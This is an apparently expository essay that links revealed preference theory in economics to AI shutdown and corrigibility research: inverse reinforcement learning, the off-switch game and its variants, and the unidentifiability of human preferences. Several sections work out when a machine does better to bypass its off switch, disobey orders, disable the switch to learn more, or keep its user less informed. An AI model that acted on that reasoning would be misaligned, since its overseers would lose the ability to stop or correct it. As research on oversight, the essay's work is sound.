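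Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP captures everything that utility maximisation implies about a finite list of purchases. Let the buyer take baskets *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ at prices *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. In the formulation of Dziewulski and colleagues, the theorem makes these statements equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers *u*ₜ, and positive numbers λₜ, such that *u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*.
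3. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function gives every basket she bought at least as high a score as anything else she could then afford.

*u*ₜ is the utility of basket *t*, and λₜ is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to her at the time. For the Monday and Friday baskets, the inequalities are *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 3λ₂. They can't both hold if λ₂ is positive, so by the theorem no suitable utility function exists.

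If she had instead spent her 14 on 3 apples and 8 pears, there would be no violation, because that basket would have cost 19 on Monday. The inequalities become *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ + 9λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 3λ₂. Setting *u*₁ = 0, *u*₂ = 3 and both λs to 1 satisfies them, and Afriat's construction then produces a utility function for *a* apples and *b* pears:

*U*(*a*, *b*) = the smaller of *a* + 2*b* − 10 and 2*a* + *b* − 11.

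But *u*₂ = 9 satisfies the inequalities just as well, and produces a different function:

*V*(*a*, *b*) = the smaller of *a* + 2*b* − 10 and 2*a* + *b* − 5.

Both functions explain both purchases, but they predict different choices if she is offered, for free, either 8 apples and 3 pears or 3 apples and 8 pears. *U* scores these baskets at 4 and 3, so it predicts that she will take the first, while *V* scores them at 4 and 9, so it predicts the second.

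This matters because economists usually estimate a utility function from the choices people have made and use it to predict what they would choose from other options, as the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel explain in a passage Beck quotes. The receipts alone don't determine which function to use. More purchases at other prices would narrow the range, as would an assumption about the function's shape. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer a reward function from observed behaviour, also use Afriat's theorem, for example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025). Theorems on inferring rewards show that behaviour can likewise fit more than one reward function.

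### The last apple

We could excuse the purchase of the gift only because we had learned something that was not on the receipts. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that nobody can tell whether any set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the person's aims or values. He therefore calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused".

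*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura 2008) quotes an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest can take the last apple or nothing, and out of politeness she takes nothing. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. Read as preferences, her choices imply that she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, even though her behaviour is perfectly ordinary.

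Bossert and Suzumura think the theory can handle this if it includes a list of forbidden choices. Each entry names a menu and an item the person may not take from it, such as the apple when the menu is one apple or nothing. The observer then compares what the person chose only with the options they could politely have taken. The guest's leaving the last apple therefore doesn't show whether she likes apples, but her taking one of two shows that she does. Bossert and Suzumura show which revised axioms such choices must satisfy. If the list is empty, their theory is the same as the ordinary one.

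This repairs the theory, but Bossert and Suzumura still agree with Sen that choices alone aren't enough. They allow any list of forbidden choices, so an observer who doesn't know the local manners has to learn them from something other than the choices. Otherwise the observer could excuse any violation of the theory by inventing a rule.

In another of Sen's cases, a man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine changes his beliefs about the house, while his preferences stay the same. He cares about what comes with the tea, and he may prefer tea in a drug-free house to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house where people take cocaine.

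Sen had also distinguished self-interest from sympathy and commitment in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools" (recounted in Peter and Schmid, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, 2005). If the shopper buys her neighbour apples because his pleasure pleases her, she acts from sympathy. If she buys them because she promised to, and would rather have kept the money, she acts from commitment, and her purchase doesn't show what would make her better off. Economists nevertheless used a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, ideas of duty and actual choices. Sen asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

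### Avocado or wasabi

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) concludes that revealed preference is an unclear notion and that economists should abandon it. Beck illustrates the argument with another of Thoma's examples. Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste, having mistaken it for avocado cream. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she likes avocado and mistook the paste for it, or likes wasabi and knew what she was eating. If we infer that she likes wasabi by the spoonful, we will predict her next meal badly. Economists don't usually meet this problem in the theory of consumer choice because, as Beck notes, the theory assumes that buyers know everything relevant about the goods.

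One can answer Hausman by including the mistake in the model, since a false belief need not hide a preference if the observer knows what the belief is. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* gives the example of a man who sees a coin land heads six times in a row. He arranges to receive blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails in a row, he swaps the berries. If he believes, as many gamblers do, that a run of heads makes tails more likely, and the reverse, then he has put blueberries on the result he expects both times, so he likes blueberries better. If he just enjoys betting that the coin will change, the observer can't tell from his choices which berry he prefers.

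### Habits, mistakes and regret

Some choices depend on neither the options nor the person's beliefs about them. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes a man who receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and chooses A without opening either file, because he always takes the one on top. An observer would mistakenly think he prefers candidate A. Defaults can mislead an observer too, since a shopper whose online apple order renews each week may keep getting apples long after she has lost interest in them.

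Observers can catch some of these habits by recording more than the options and the choice. If somebody reverses the pile and the man now picks B, only position mattered. Rubinstein and Salant suggest including such details in models of choice, and show that an observer who knows how someone decides can learn from choices that violate the usual axioms. In their example, a traveller first crosses off any resort that has fewer stars and costs more than another on the list, then picks her favourite from the rest. She may choose resort C over resort A when only those two are available, but choose A once the list includes a third resort with more stars and a lower price than C. The observer can infer from her choices which resorts she rules out and how she ranks the rest.

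Consistent choices can mislead too. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who always chooses whatever makes him least happy, because of a fault in his thinking or a bad rule of thumb. His purchases would pass every test of consistency, but the utility function that fit them would rank his options in the reverse of the order he prefers. The party guest who regretted finishing the chips is a milder case.

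Bernheim and Rangel propose a way to judge what is good for people that still uses their choices as the evidence. They discard choices made under conditions known to mislead, for example when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another if the person never picks the second when both are available. If we discard nothing, the fruit buyer's two baskets are unranked, since she picked each once when she could have had the other. If we learn that the stallholder had swapped Friday's price labels, we can discard Friday's purchase and rank the basket of 4 and 3 higher.

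The rule is only as reliable as the evidence for discarding a choice. If the observer's only reason for calling Friday's purchase a mistake is that it conflicts with Monday's, they could just as well discard Monday's. The rule also can't help when every choice of a certain kind is made under misleading conditions, as may be true of emergency shutdowns.

### Is consistent choice enough?

Some economists reply that all these objections concern psychology, which economics can do without. On this view, saying that someone prefers pears only describes a pattern in what she would choose. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts older theories, which start from a preference and derive the choice, with revealed preference theory, which starts from the choice and uses the preference ordering only to represent it.

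Beck describes the advantages of this view. Choices are most of the evidence economists have, and the view removes one uncertain step between that evidence and the conclusion. Economists also needn't wait for psychologists to agree on how people decide, and one theory can cover people who decide in very different ways. For many purposes this is reasonable. A wholesaler deciding how many apples to order doesn't care whether the shopper eats them herself, as long as she keeps buying them.

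Beck still rejects the view, partly because it makes explanations circular. If a preference is just a pattern of choices, then "she ordered the falafel because she prefers vegetarian food" means only that she chose it because she chooses such things. He argues that economists can have the same advantages if they treat preferences as mental states defined by their causes and effects, without specifying how the brain produces them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, economists have largely not followed Samuelson in defining preference by choice, and philosophers still dispute what the economists' concept refers to.

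The defence is much weaker for a machine that is supposed to do what a particular person wants. A system could learn that its operator presses the shutdown button whenever the fire alarm sounds, and predict her presses perfectly. Those predictions still wouldn't show whether she would want it off if she knew the alarm was false. To work that out, the system has to separate what she wants from what she believes, which is unnecessary according to the defence.

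### The press as a purchase

A press reveals a preference only among the options the operator thought she had. If the desk has only a shutdown button, she may press it even when she just wants a pause. If she knows there is also a pause button, pressing shutdown shows that she wants more than a pause. Designers can make a press more informative by adding alternatives, but a new button can also change her beliefs, as the cocaine did for the guest. If the company installs a red button marked "emergency", she may conclude that the system is more dangerous than she had thought.

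Manners and rules can also keep people from choosing what they prefer. A junior operator may believe that only the shift supervisor should press the button. If she leaves it alone, she is like a guest who leaves the last apple out of politeness, and an observer who applies Bossert and Suzumura's method would infer nothing about whether she wants the system to run.

Some preferences never appear in anyone's choices. Rubinstein and Salant show this with a game in which two players do best if both choose *a*, less well if both choose *b*, and worst if their choices differ. Suppose a shutdown requires two operators to turn their keys together, and a single turned key only sets off a siren. Both operators prefer a shutdown to a running system, and a running system to a siren. If each expects the other to do nothing, neither turns a key. Their inaction shows that they prefer a running system to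 a siren, but neither ever gets to choose between a running system and a shutdown.

The operator's beliefs about the button matter as much as her menu. If she mistakes it for a light switch, like Sam with the wasabi, her press shows that she prefers a lit room. An observer who knows about her mistake can still learn this preference from the press, just as we can learn the man's taste in berries from his bets.

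The observer also has to know whom a person is acting for. An operator who shuts the system down because the manual requires it above a certain temperature may herself think the limit is far too cautious. Her use of the button shows her employer's preferences, or her commitment to her job, just as the gift shows the neighbour's taste. If the log lists every user as "operator", a system may also mistake two people who disagree for one person who keeps changing her mind.

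Prices help an observer interpret a purchase, and the desk has nothing closely comparable. On Monday the shopper could have afforded 35 other baskets of whole apples and pears, counting the empty one, and by choosing 4 and 3 she ranked that basket at least as high as each of them. A press on a desk with one button ranks only two options. When prices change, the shopper also has to choose again from a different but overlapping set of baskets, so an observer can discover that the model of her is wrong. The observer needed the second purchase to notice something odd about the fruit and ask whether one basket was a gift. A single press can't violate the weak axiom, so an observer can't use it to discover an error in this way.

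If the operator has to write a two-hour report after every shutdown, pressing the button shows that, given her beliefs, she thought stopping the system was worth at least two hours of paperwork. An experimenter could vary the length of the report to estimate how strongly she wants shutdowns in different situations, much as an economist uses price changes to estimate demand. But a longer report would also discourage her from pressing the button when she has good reason to.

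## Models that treat a button press as evidence

An experimenter can learn how strongly an operator wants a shutdown by varying the paperwork it requires, but only by assuming that the operator's choices follow her wishes fairly closely. AI researchers state such assumptions as probabilities. They specify how likely a person would be to press the button for each thing she might want, then infer what she wants from a press.

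### Walking around the rug

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and a program learns by trial and error how to earn high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with somebody's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

Suppose a household robot watches a woman cross a room with a rug in the middle. She can take four steps across the rug or six steps around it. The robot assumes that each step lowers her reward by 1, and it considers two reward functions. In one, treading on the rug lowers her reward by another 4, and in the other, the rug makes no difference.

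| | Across the rug | Around the rug |
|---|---|---|
| She minds about the rug | −8 | −6 |
| She doesn't mind | −4 | −6 |

She takes a detour. A robot that assumed she was perfectly rational would become certain that she minds, since otherwise the detour would be a mistake. But she may have made that mistake because she was looking at her phone.

Researchers often assume instead that people are noisily rational, choosing better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person chooses option *c* as

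P(*c*) = exp(β·*r*(*c*)) / (sum of exp(β·*r*(*c*′)) over every option *c*′ she had).

Here *r*(*c*) is the reward of the option, and β measures how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality. (Some papers divide by β, so that a low value means a rational person.)

With β = 1, the woman goes around the rug with probability 0.88 if she minds about it and 0.12 if she doesn't. A robot that began with even odds would be 88% confident that she minds after one detour and 98% confident after two. With β = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, so the robot would learn almost nothing from one detour. The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward, so a careful person with mild preferences behaves exactly like a careless person with strong ones. This is one of several reasons why behaviour alone doesn't settle what someone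 wants.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential rule from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", settling for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many patterns of choice have the same average shortfall. Jeon and colleagues pick the most random one, arguing that any other would build in an extra assumption about the person. That pattern is the exponential rule, with a higher β for a smaller ε. This makes the rule a sensible default when we know only a person's average shortfall, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

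### What else could she have done?

The sum in the formula runs over every option the person had, so the robot needs that set of options to compute it. Jeon and colleagues use this to apply one rule to very different kinds of behaviour. For each kind, they specify a set of options and translate each option into something the robot might do. The translation is needed because the reward function scores the robot's routes, not words, pushes or button presses.

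| What the person does | Options she chose from | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | The two routes | The route she picked |
| Demonstrates a route | Every possible route | The route she demonstrated |
| Pushes the robot aside | Every possible push | The robot's route, bent to pass through the new position |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she might have given | Any route that obeys the instruction |
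| Presses "off" | Pressing "off" or doing nothing | The route so far, followed by standing still |

The option of doing nothing stands for the route the robot was going to take. If the person is perfectly rational, a press therefore shows that

*r*(route so far, then standing still) ≥ *r*(planned route).

If the person is noisily rational, her button press makes this inequality more likely. Whether or not her choices are noisy, she has compared only two routes. A demonstration can provide much more information, because the person implicitly ranks her route above every other one.

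The options a person passes over are also evidence of what she wants. If she tells a robot, "Do not go into the water," it could obey by standing still all day. But she could have told it to stand still, and her choice of the other instruction suggests that she wants it to go somewhere. The same reasoning applies when she presses the shutdown button, because she could perhaps have pushed the robot onto a better route instead.

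Suppose the robot's current plan is worth −2 and being off is worth 0. The robot doesn't know whether a correction would raise the plan's value to +2 or leave it at −2. It considers both equally likely and assumes β = 1. The person presses "off".

If her only options were "off" and doing nothing, she would press "off" with probability 0.88 whether or not the plan could be rescued, so the press would not be evidence either way. If she could also correct the robot, she would press "off" with probability 0.12 when a correction would work and 0.79 when it wouldn't, so a press should make the robot about 87% confident that the plan is beyond repair. That conclusion would be unfounded if she had never heard of the correction lever, even if the robot had the right β and had recorded the press perfectly.

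Jeon and colleagues call the decision about which kind of feedback to give a "meta-choice" and model it as a separate choice with its own β. They also warn that nobody observes an implicit set of options, so a robot may assume the wrong set and learn the wrong reward. The translation can also be wrong, as when a user presses "off" thinking it sends the robot back to its charging dock and so expresses no preference for it to stand still in the corridor.

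### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person ignores the machine, as Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). But a woman who knows that a robot is learning from her might walk around a rug with exaggerated care to show the robot that it should avoid the rug. Even after the robot has estimated her reward function, it still has to decide how to act while it is unsure of that estimate.

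An assistance game treats the person and the machine as players with a shared goal. Such games grew out of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan introduced in 2016. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, list three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Since the machine judges its actions by the person's utility function, it may have a reason to ask before acting or to let the person overrule it.

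### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this approach to a shutdown button. A machine has a plan whose value to the person is *U*. She knows *U*, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also announce the plan and wait, in which case she either presses "off" or lets it go ahead. Both players receive the same payoff:

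| Machine's move | She would press "off" | She would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | *U* |
| Acts at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person presses the button exactly when *U* is negative. The main theorem is that a machine facing such a person never loses by waiting, and strictly gains if it thinks that *U* could be positive and could be negative. The reason is fairly simple. Compared with acting at once, waiting avoids the bad plans, and compared with switching itself off, it keeps the good ones. The machine's gain over its next-best move is the smaller of the two benefits:

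gain = min( average loss avoided, average benefit kept ),

where each average counts the other cases as zero. This is the same principle by which free information can't hurt someone who uses it well.

The shutdown problem looked harder in the first section because the formula there treated the probability of a press as independent of the plan's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show what follows from the same assumption here. Suppose lightning trips the switch with probability *q*. Waiting is then worth (1 − *q*) times the plan's average value, so it never beats both acting and switching off. A machine has a reason to preserve its off switch only if the person is more likely to press it when the plan is bad.

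The guarantee is also fragile, because when the machine is certain what *U* is, waiting is optimal only if the person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

### One press, two readings

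The following example shows the importance of the person's error rate. A machine has a plan worth +2 with probability 0.9 and −3 with probability 0.1. Being off is worth 0. The person knows whether the plan is good or bad but makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, stopping a good plan or allowing a bad one.

Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5.

If the machine waits, a good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad plan with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

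0.9(1 − *e*) × 2 − 0.1*e* × 3 = 1.8 − 2.1*e*.

Waiting is better if *e* is below 1/7, or about 14%.

Now suppose the machine waits and she presses the button. If *e* = 0.1, the probability of a good plan and a mistaken press is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability of a bad plan and a correct press is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The press lowers the chance that the plan is good from 90% to 50%. The plan is now worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the machine does best to stop. If *e* = 0.2, the two probabilities are 0.18 and 0.08. The plan still has a 69% chance of being good and is worth about +0.46, so the machine does better to continue.

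| Error rate *e* | Value of waiting | Chance that the plan is good, after a press | Plan's expected value, after a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 0% | −3.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 50% | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 69% | +0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 90% | +1.50 |

The hand, the button and the plan are the same in every row. The machine interprets the press in opposite ways at assumed error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and it can't determine from the press itself which rate is right. In the last row, her choice is as random as a coin toss, so the press is no evidence of what she wants.

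The expected value after a press changes sign at an error rate of 1/7, the same rate at which waiting stops being worthwhile. The two thresholds match because asking someone is useful only if her answer could change your mind. A machine that assumes *e* = 0.2 would therefore bypass the switch beforehand rather than wait for a press and then dispute it.

More evidence could change this. Suppose *e* = 0.2 and a second person, who judges the plan independently, also presses a button. The chance that the plan is good then falls to 36%, and the plan is worth −1.2. But if both people pressed because of the same false fire alarm, the second press adds no information. Jeon and colleagues combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct only if the signals are independent once we know what the person wants. If a frightened operator hits the button five times, treating each press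 as independent would overcount the evidence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the noisily rational rule in their own analysis, so the error rate depends on how much is at stake. With β = 1 (in the convention of the formula above), the person would stop the +2 plan 12% of the time and allow the −3 plan 5% of the time. Waiting is then worth 1.57, and the machine waits. With β = 0.5, those error rates rise to 27% and 18%, waiting is worth 1.26, and the machine acts.

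For a machine whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they also derive a general formula:

gain from waiting = σ² × *s* − |μ| × *k*.

Here *s* is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the plan rises with the plan's value, and *k* is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term offsets this loss and grows with the machine's uncertainty and with *s*.

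The noisily rational rule assumes that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. This is reasonable for someone choosing between two similar options, but not for the operator with the false alarm on her screen, who would press just as readily whether the plan was worth 2 or 20. If the plan were worth +20, the rule with β = 1 would put the chance of a mistaken press at about two in a billion, so a machine using it would treat the press as almost conclusive evidence against the plan.

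Designers might try to get the machine to defer by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Suppose the machine in the example assigns equal probability to good and bad plans, when 90% are in fact good. With *e* = 0.2, it would wait and accept a press. But waiting is really worth 1.38 and acting is worth 1.5, so the extra caution loses 0.12 per plan. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most valuable to its users when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating that uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

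"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that in its game the press is the machine's only source of information about what the person wants. If the machine had other sources, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it can, and then decide for itself.

### The cautious operator and the lax one

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and the exponential rule, which they consider unrealistic. They show that, whatever the machine believes, its best move depends on five numbers: the probability *p* that the plan is good, its average value *g* if good and *b* if bad, and the probabilities *c* and *d* that the person judges correctly in each case. The value of waiting is

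*p* × *c* × *g* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *b*.

(The published theorem has *d* where it should have 1 − *d*, but the proof has the right term.)

Whether the machine waits for an operator can depend on which kind of error she makes. The plan from before is worth 1.5 if the machine acts at once. A lax operator never stops a good plan but allows nine bad plans out of ten. Waiting for her is worth 1.8 − 0.27 = 1.53, so the machine waits. A cautious operator stops every bad plan but also one good plan in five. Waiting for her is worth only 1.44, so the machine bypasses her. The machine defers to the lax operator because she rarely presses the button, and when she does, the plan is certainly bad. When the cautious operator presses it, the plan is still worth about +0.21 on average.

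The ranking reverses if a bad plan is worth −30. Waiting for the cautious operator is still worth 1.44, which is now better than either acting (−1.2) or being off. Waiting for the lax operator is worth −0.9, so the machine would switch itself off rather than rely on her. Companies presumably train operators of dangerous systems to be cautious, so a machine that underestimated the harm it could do would tend to discount the operators best suited to stopping it.

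Wängberg and colleagues fit human error into standard game theory by treating a person who errs as a rational player trying to minimise her utility. Benavoli and colleagues object that this is counterintuitive. This representation works in the off-switch game because there are only two options, so the wrong one is also the worst. If there were a pause button as well, a person might err by choosing the second-best option, and the representation would no longer fit.

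### Obeying less as it learns more

Milli and colleagues study a robot that receives an order from a person at every step and may follow it or do something else. Their simulations have ten possible actions, each with ten features, and the person's reward is a weighted sum of the features. She knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders. She is noisily rational, so some of her orders are mistakes.

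The best robot for a perfectly rational person would simply obey her. If she isn't perfectly rational, a robot with a correct model of human behavior can do better by acting on what it has learned about her preferences, but only by sometimes disobeying. As the simulated robot learned her preferences, it followed fewer orders, until it obeyed only those that were best for her. A more error-prone person had more to gain from such a robot in the long run, but the robot took longer to learn from her. This suggests the objection that a machine that has learned enough will stop deferring altogether.

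In this model, orders are evidence, as button presses are, and the robot can misread them. Milli and colleagues examine two mistakes in the robot's model of the person. One is an incorrect β. A robot that combines her orders with prior beliefs about her preferences may act differently as a result, as the machine with the +2 plan did. But a robot that ignores its prior beliefs and chooses the weights that make her orders most probable takes the same actions whatever β it assumes. In the example, a press is more probable if the plan is bad than if it is good, as long as *e* is below one half, so a machine that used only this comparison would stop at both *e* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.2. However, it would sometimes abandon plans that were probably good.

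Leaving out a feature the person cares about is a more serious mistake than including an irrelevant one. Suppose the person cares about noise, but the robot's model of her preferences doesn't include it. When she orders the robot to take a quiet but less efficient route, it treats her choice as an error. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary at first but eventually performed as well as possible.

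Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot obey its first ten orders regardless and check, for each one, whether a model fitted to that order alone would have recommended the same action. If it often would not have, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the robot's performance when features were missing and didn't reduce it in the long run when they weren't. Since shutdowns are rare, a machine would have to rely on everyday orders for this check. Milli and colleagues also accept that real people aren't truly noisily rational, and conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

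### A rational person who can't see everything

In the original off-switch game, the person knows exactly what the machine's plan is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see something the other can't. The paper finds that the machine may then do better by not waiting for the person's decision, even if she is perfectly rational.

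In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Her assistant has obtained some code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

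| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from letting it run, so she presses "off". A user with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = +2, so she lets it run. The average payoff is +1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = +7/4.

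If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 presses "off" even when the code is legacy code that would have worked. Her press is rational because she can't see the code, even though it turns out to be wrong. An observer who counted such presses as errors would mistake her lack of information for poor judgment. Telling her what the code is would solve the problem here. She would then run only the code that works on her machine, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = +2, and the assistant could always wait.

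Garber and colleagues show that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant does best by always waiting if the user can see only the first digit of her version number. If she can see the whole number, the best arrangement is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking. When it does ask, she can infer that it has the other kind, and she now knows enough about her computer to use that inference. Allowing the assistant to send a limited number of messages can also make it defer less. The answer is simple only in the extreme cases, where one side knows everything the other does and can make the decision alone.

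These arrangements require the user to know the assistant's policy and draw the right conclusion when it asks. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a user who infers nothing from being asked. Giving such a user more information can lower the average payoff, so an assistant trying to help her may have an incentive to keep her less informed.

### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

In the original game, the machine's uncertainty is an assumption, but Benavoli and colleagues derive it from learning. The person tells the machine about some of her preferences, for example that she likes a risotto with 6.5 units of butter better than one with 3.5. The machine uses these comparisons to estimate her utility function, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. They ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons in each, using four ways of calculating the estimate. Machines sometimes deferred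 when they used one of the three methods that tracked remaining uncertainty, but never when they used the fourth, which produced a single best guess, as a standard neural network would.

That result follows from the same mathematics as the theorem about a machine that is certain of *U*, so the simulations illustrate it more than they test it. The simulated people also made exactly the kind of random errors that the machines were programmed to expect. But it is still a useful warning that a machine can behave as if it were certain merely because its designers chose a method that doesn't represent uncertainty.

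Benavoli and colleagues also consider what happens when communicating with the person reduces utility. A machine that is sure of the person's utility function will then never defer, even to someone perfectly rational. In the example with the +2 plan, waiting for a perfect judge gains 0.3 over acting at once, so the machine would bypass her if consulting her reduced utility by more than 0.3. At *e* = 0.1, a reduction of 0.09 would be enough. Similarly, if an operator has to write a two-hour report after each shutdown, a machine that counted those two hours would have less reason to wait for her.

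Other work changes the moves or the payoffs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special assistance game in which the machine can also block a shutdown or cause one. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the original game to the probability that the person is rational and the probability that she prefers the action, and places it in a multi-agent framework. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from the game with private information but gives the machine a small set of separate utilities, including a penalty designed to keep the off switch working, so whether the machine stops no longer depends entirely on what it infers from a press.

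All the results about deferring out of uncertainty assume that the machine already wants what is best for the person and is only unsure what that is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building such a machine is a difficult open problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems will typically have settled goals instead of being uncertain about them, though it also mentions Paul Christiano's rival view that training which rewards deference could make a system reliably corrigible. If the conjecture is right, a system with settled goals could correctly infer from a press that the operator wants it off and still have no reason to stop.

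## Why behaviour alone does not settle what someone wants

In the earlier example of the off-switch game, a machine that assumed the person errs 10% of the time did best to obey when she pressed the switch, and one that assumed 20% did best to carry on. A machine can't find the right figure just by watching her for long enough, because her behaviour depends both on what she wants and on how she acts on it, and the machine sees only the behaviour.

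Suppose an operator presses the shutdown button whenever the alarm sounds and at no other time. Here are three explanations:

- She wants the system off during an alarm, and she acts rationally.
- She wants the system on during an alarm, but she reliably does the opposite of what serves her.
- She has no preference either way. The alarm makes her hand move, as a tap below the knee makes a leg kick.

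All three predict the same presses. A machine trying to serve her should stop in the first case and keep running in the second. In the third, her press gives it no reason to do either.

Nobody would take the second explanation seriously, but the machine needs a reason to reject it, and the counterfactual tests described earlier don't provide one. An operator who wants the system on, likes paperwork and always does what serves her least would act exactly like the rational operator in every test. The tests do detect a simple reflex, but an observer could still suppose that the operator has a separate reflex for each situation, including one for when somebody has told her that the system will stop.

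### Splitting behaviour in two

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. It contains all her good sense, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if

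*p*(*R*) = π.

The observer in the argument knows the operator's policy π perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so watching her for longer can't reveal anything new. This is far more than anyone could learn about a real operator.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. The operator's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting the system off, wanting it on, or wanting something unrelated, as long as we may assume that she is bad enough at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial and compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further premises.

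A machine that has to act without knowing what a person wants can serve that person badly. Its regret is the reward it could have obtained for the person minus the reward it did obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

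### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. This rule, known as Occam's razor, might seem to count against the operator who always defeats her own purposes. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then construct three strange explanations that fit any policy whatever:

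| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else |

The first is the long list of reflexes. In the second, the operator cares only about doing what she does anyway, and in the third she hates everything she does. The proof that these explanations are simple has three steps:

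1. Take the shortest compatible pair of planner and reward function. A few extra lines of code can run the planner on the reward function and produce her policy, so the policy takes little more code than the pair.
2. Given her policy, a few more lines can construct any of the three strange pairs.
3. Each strange pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair.

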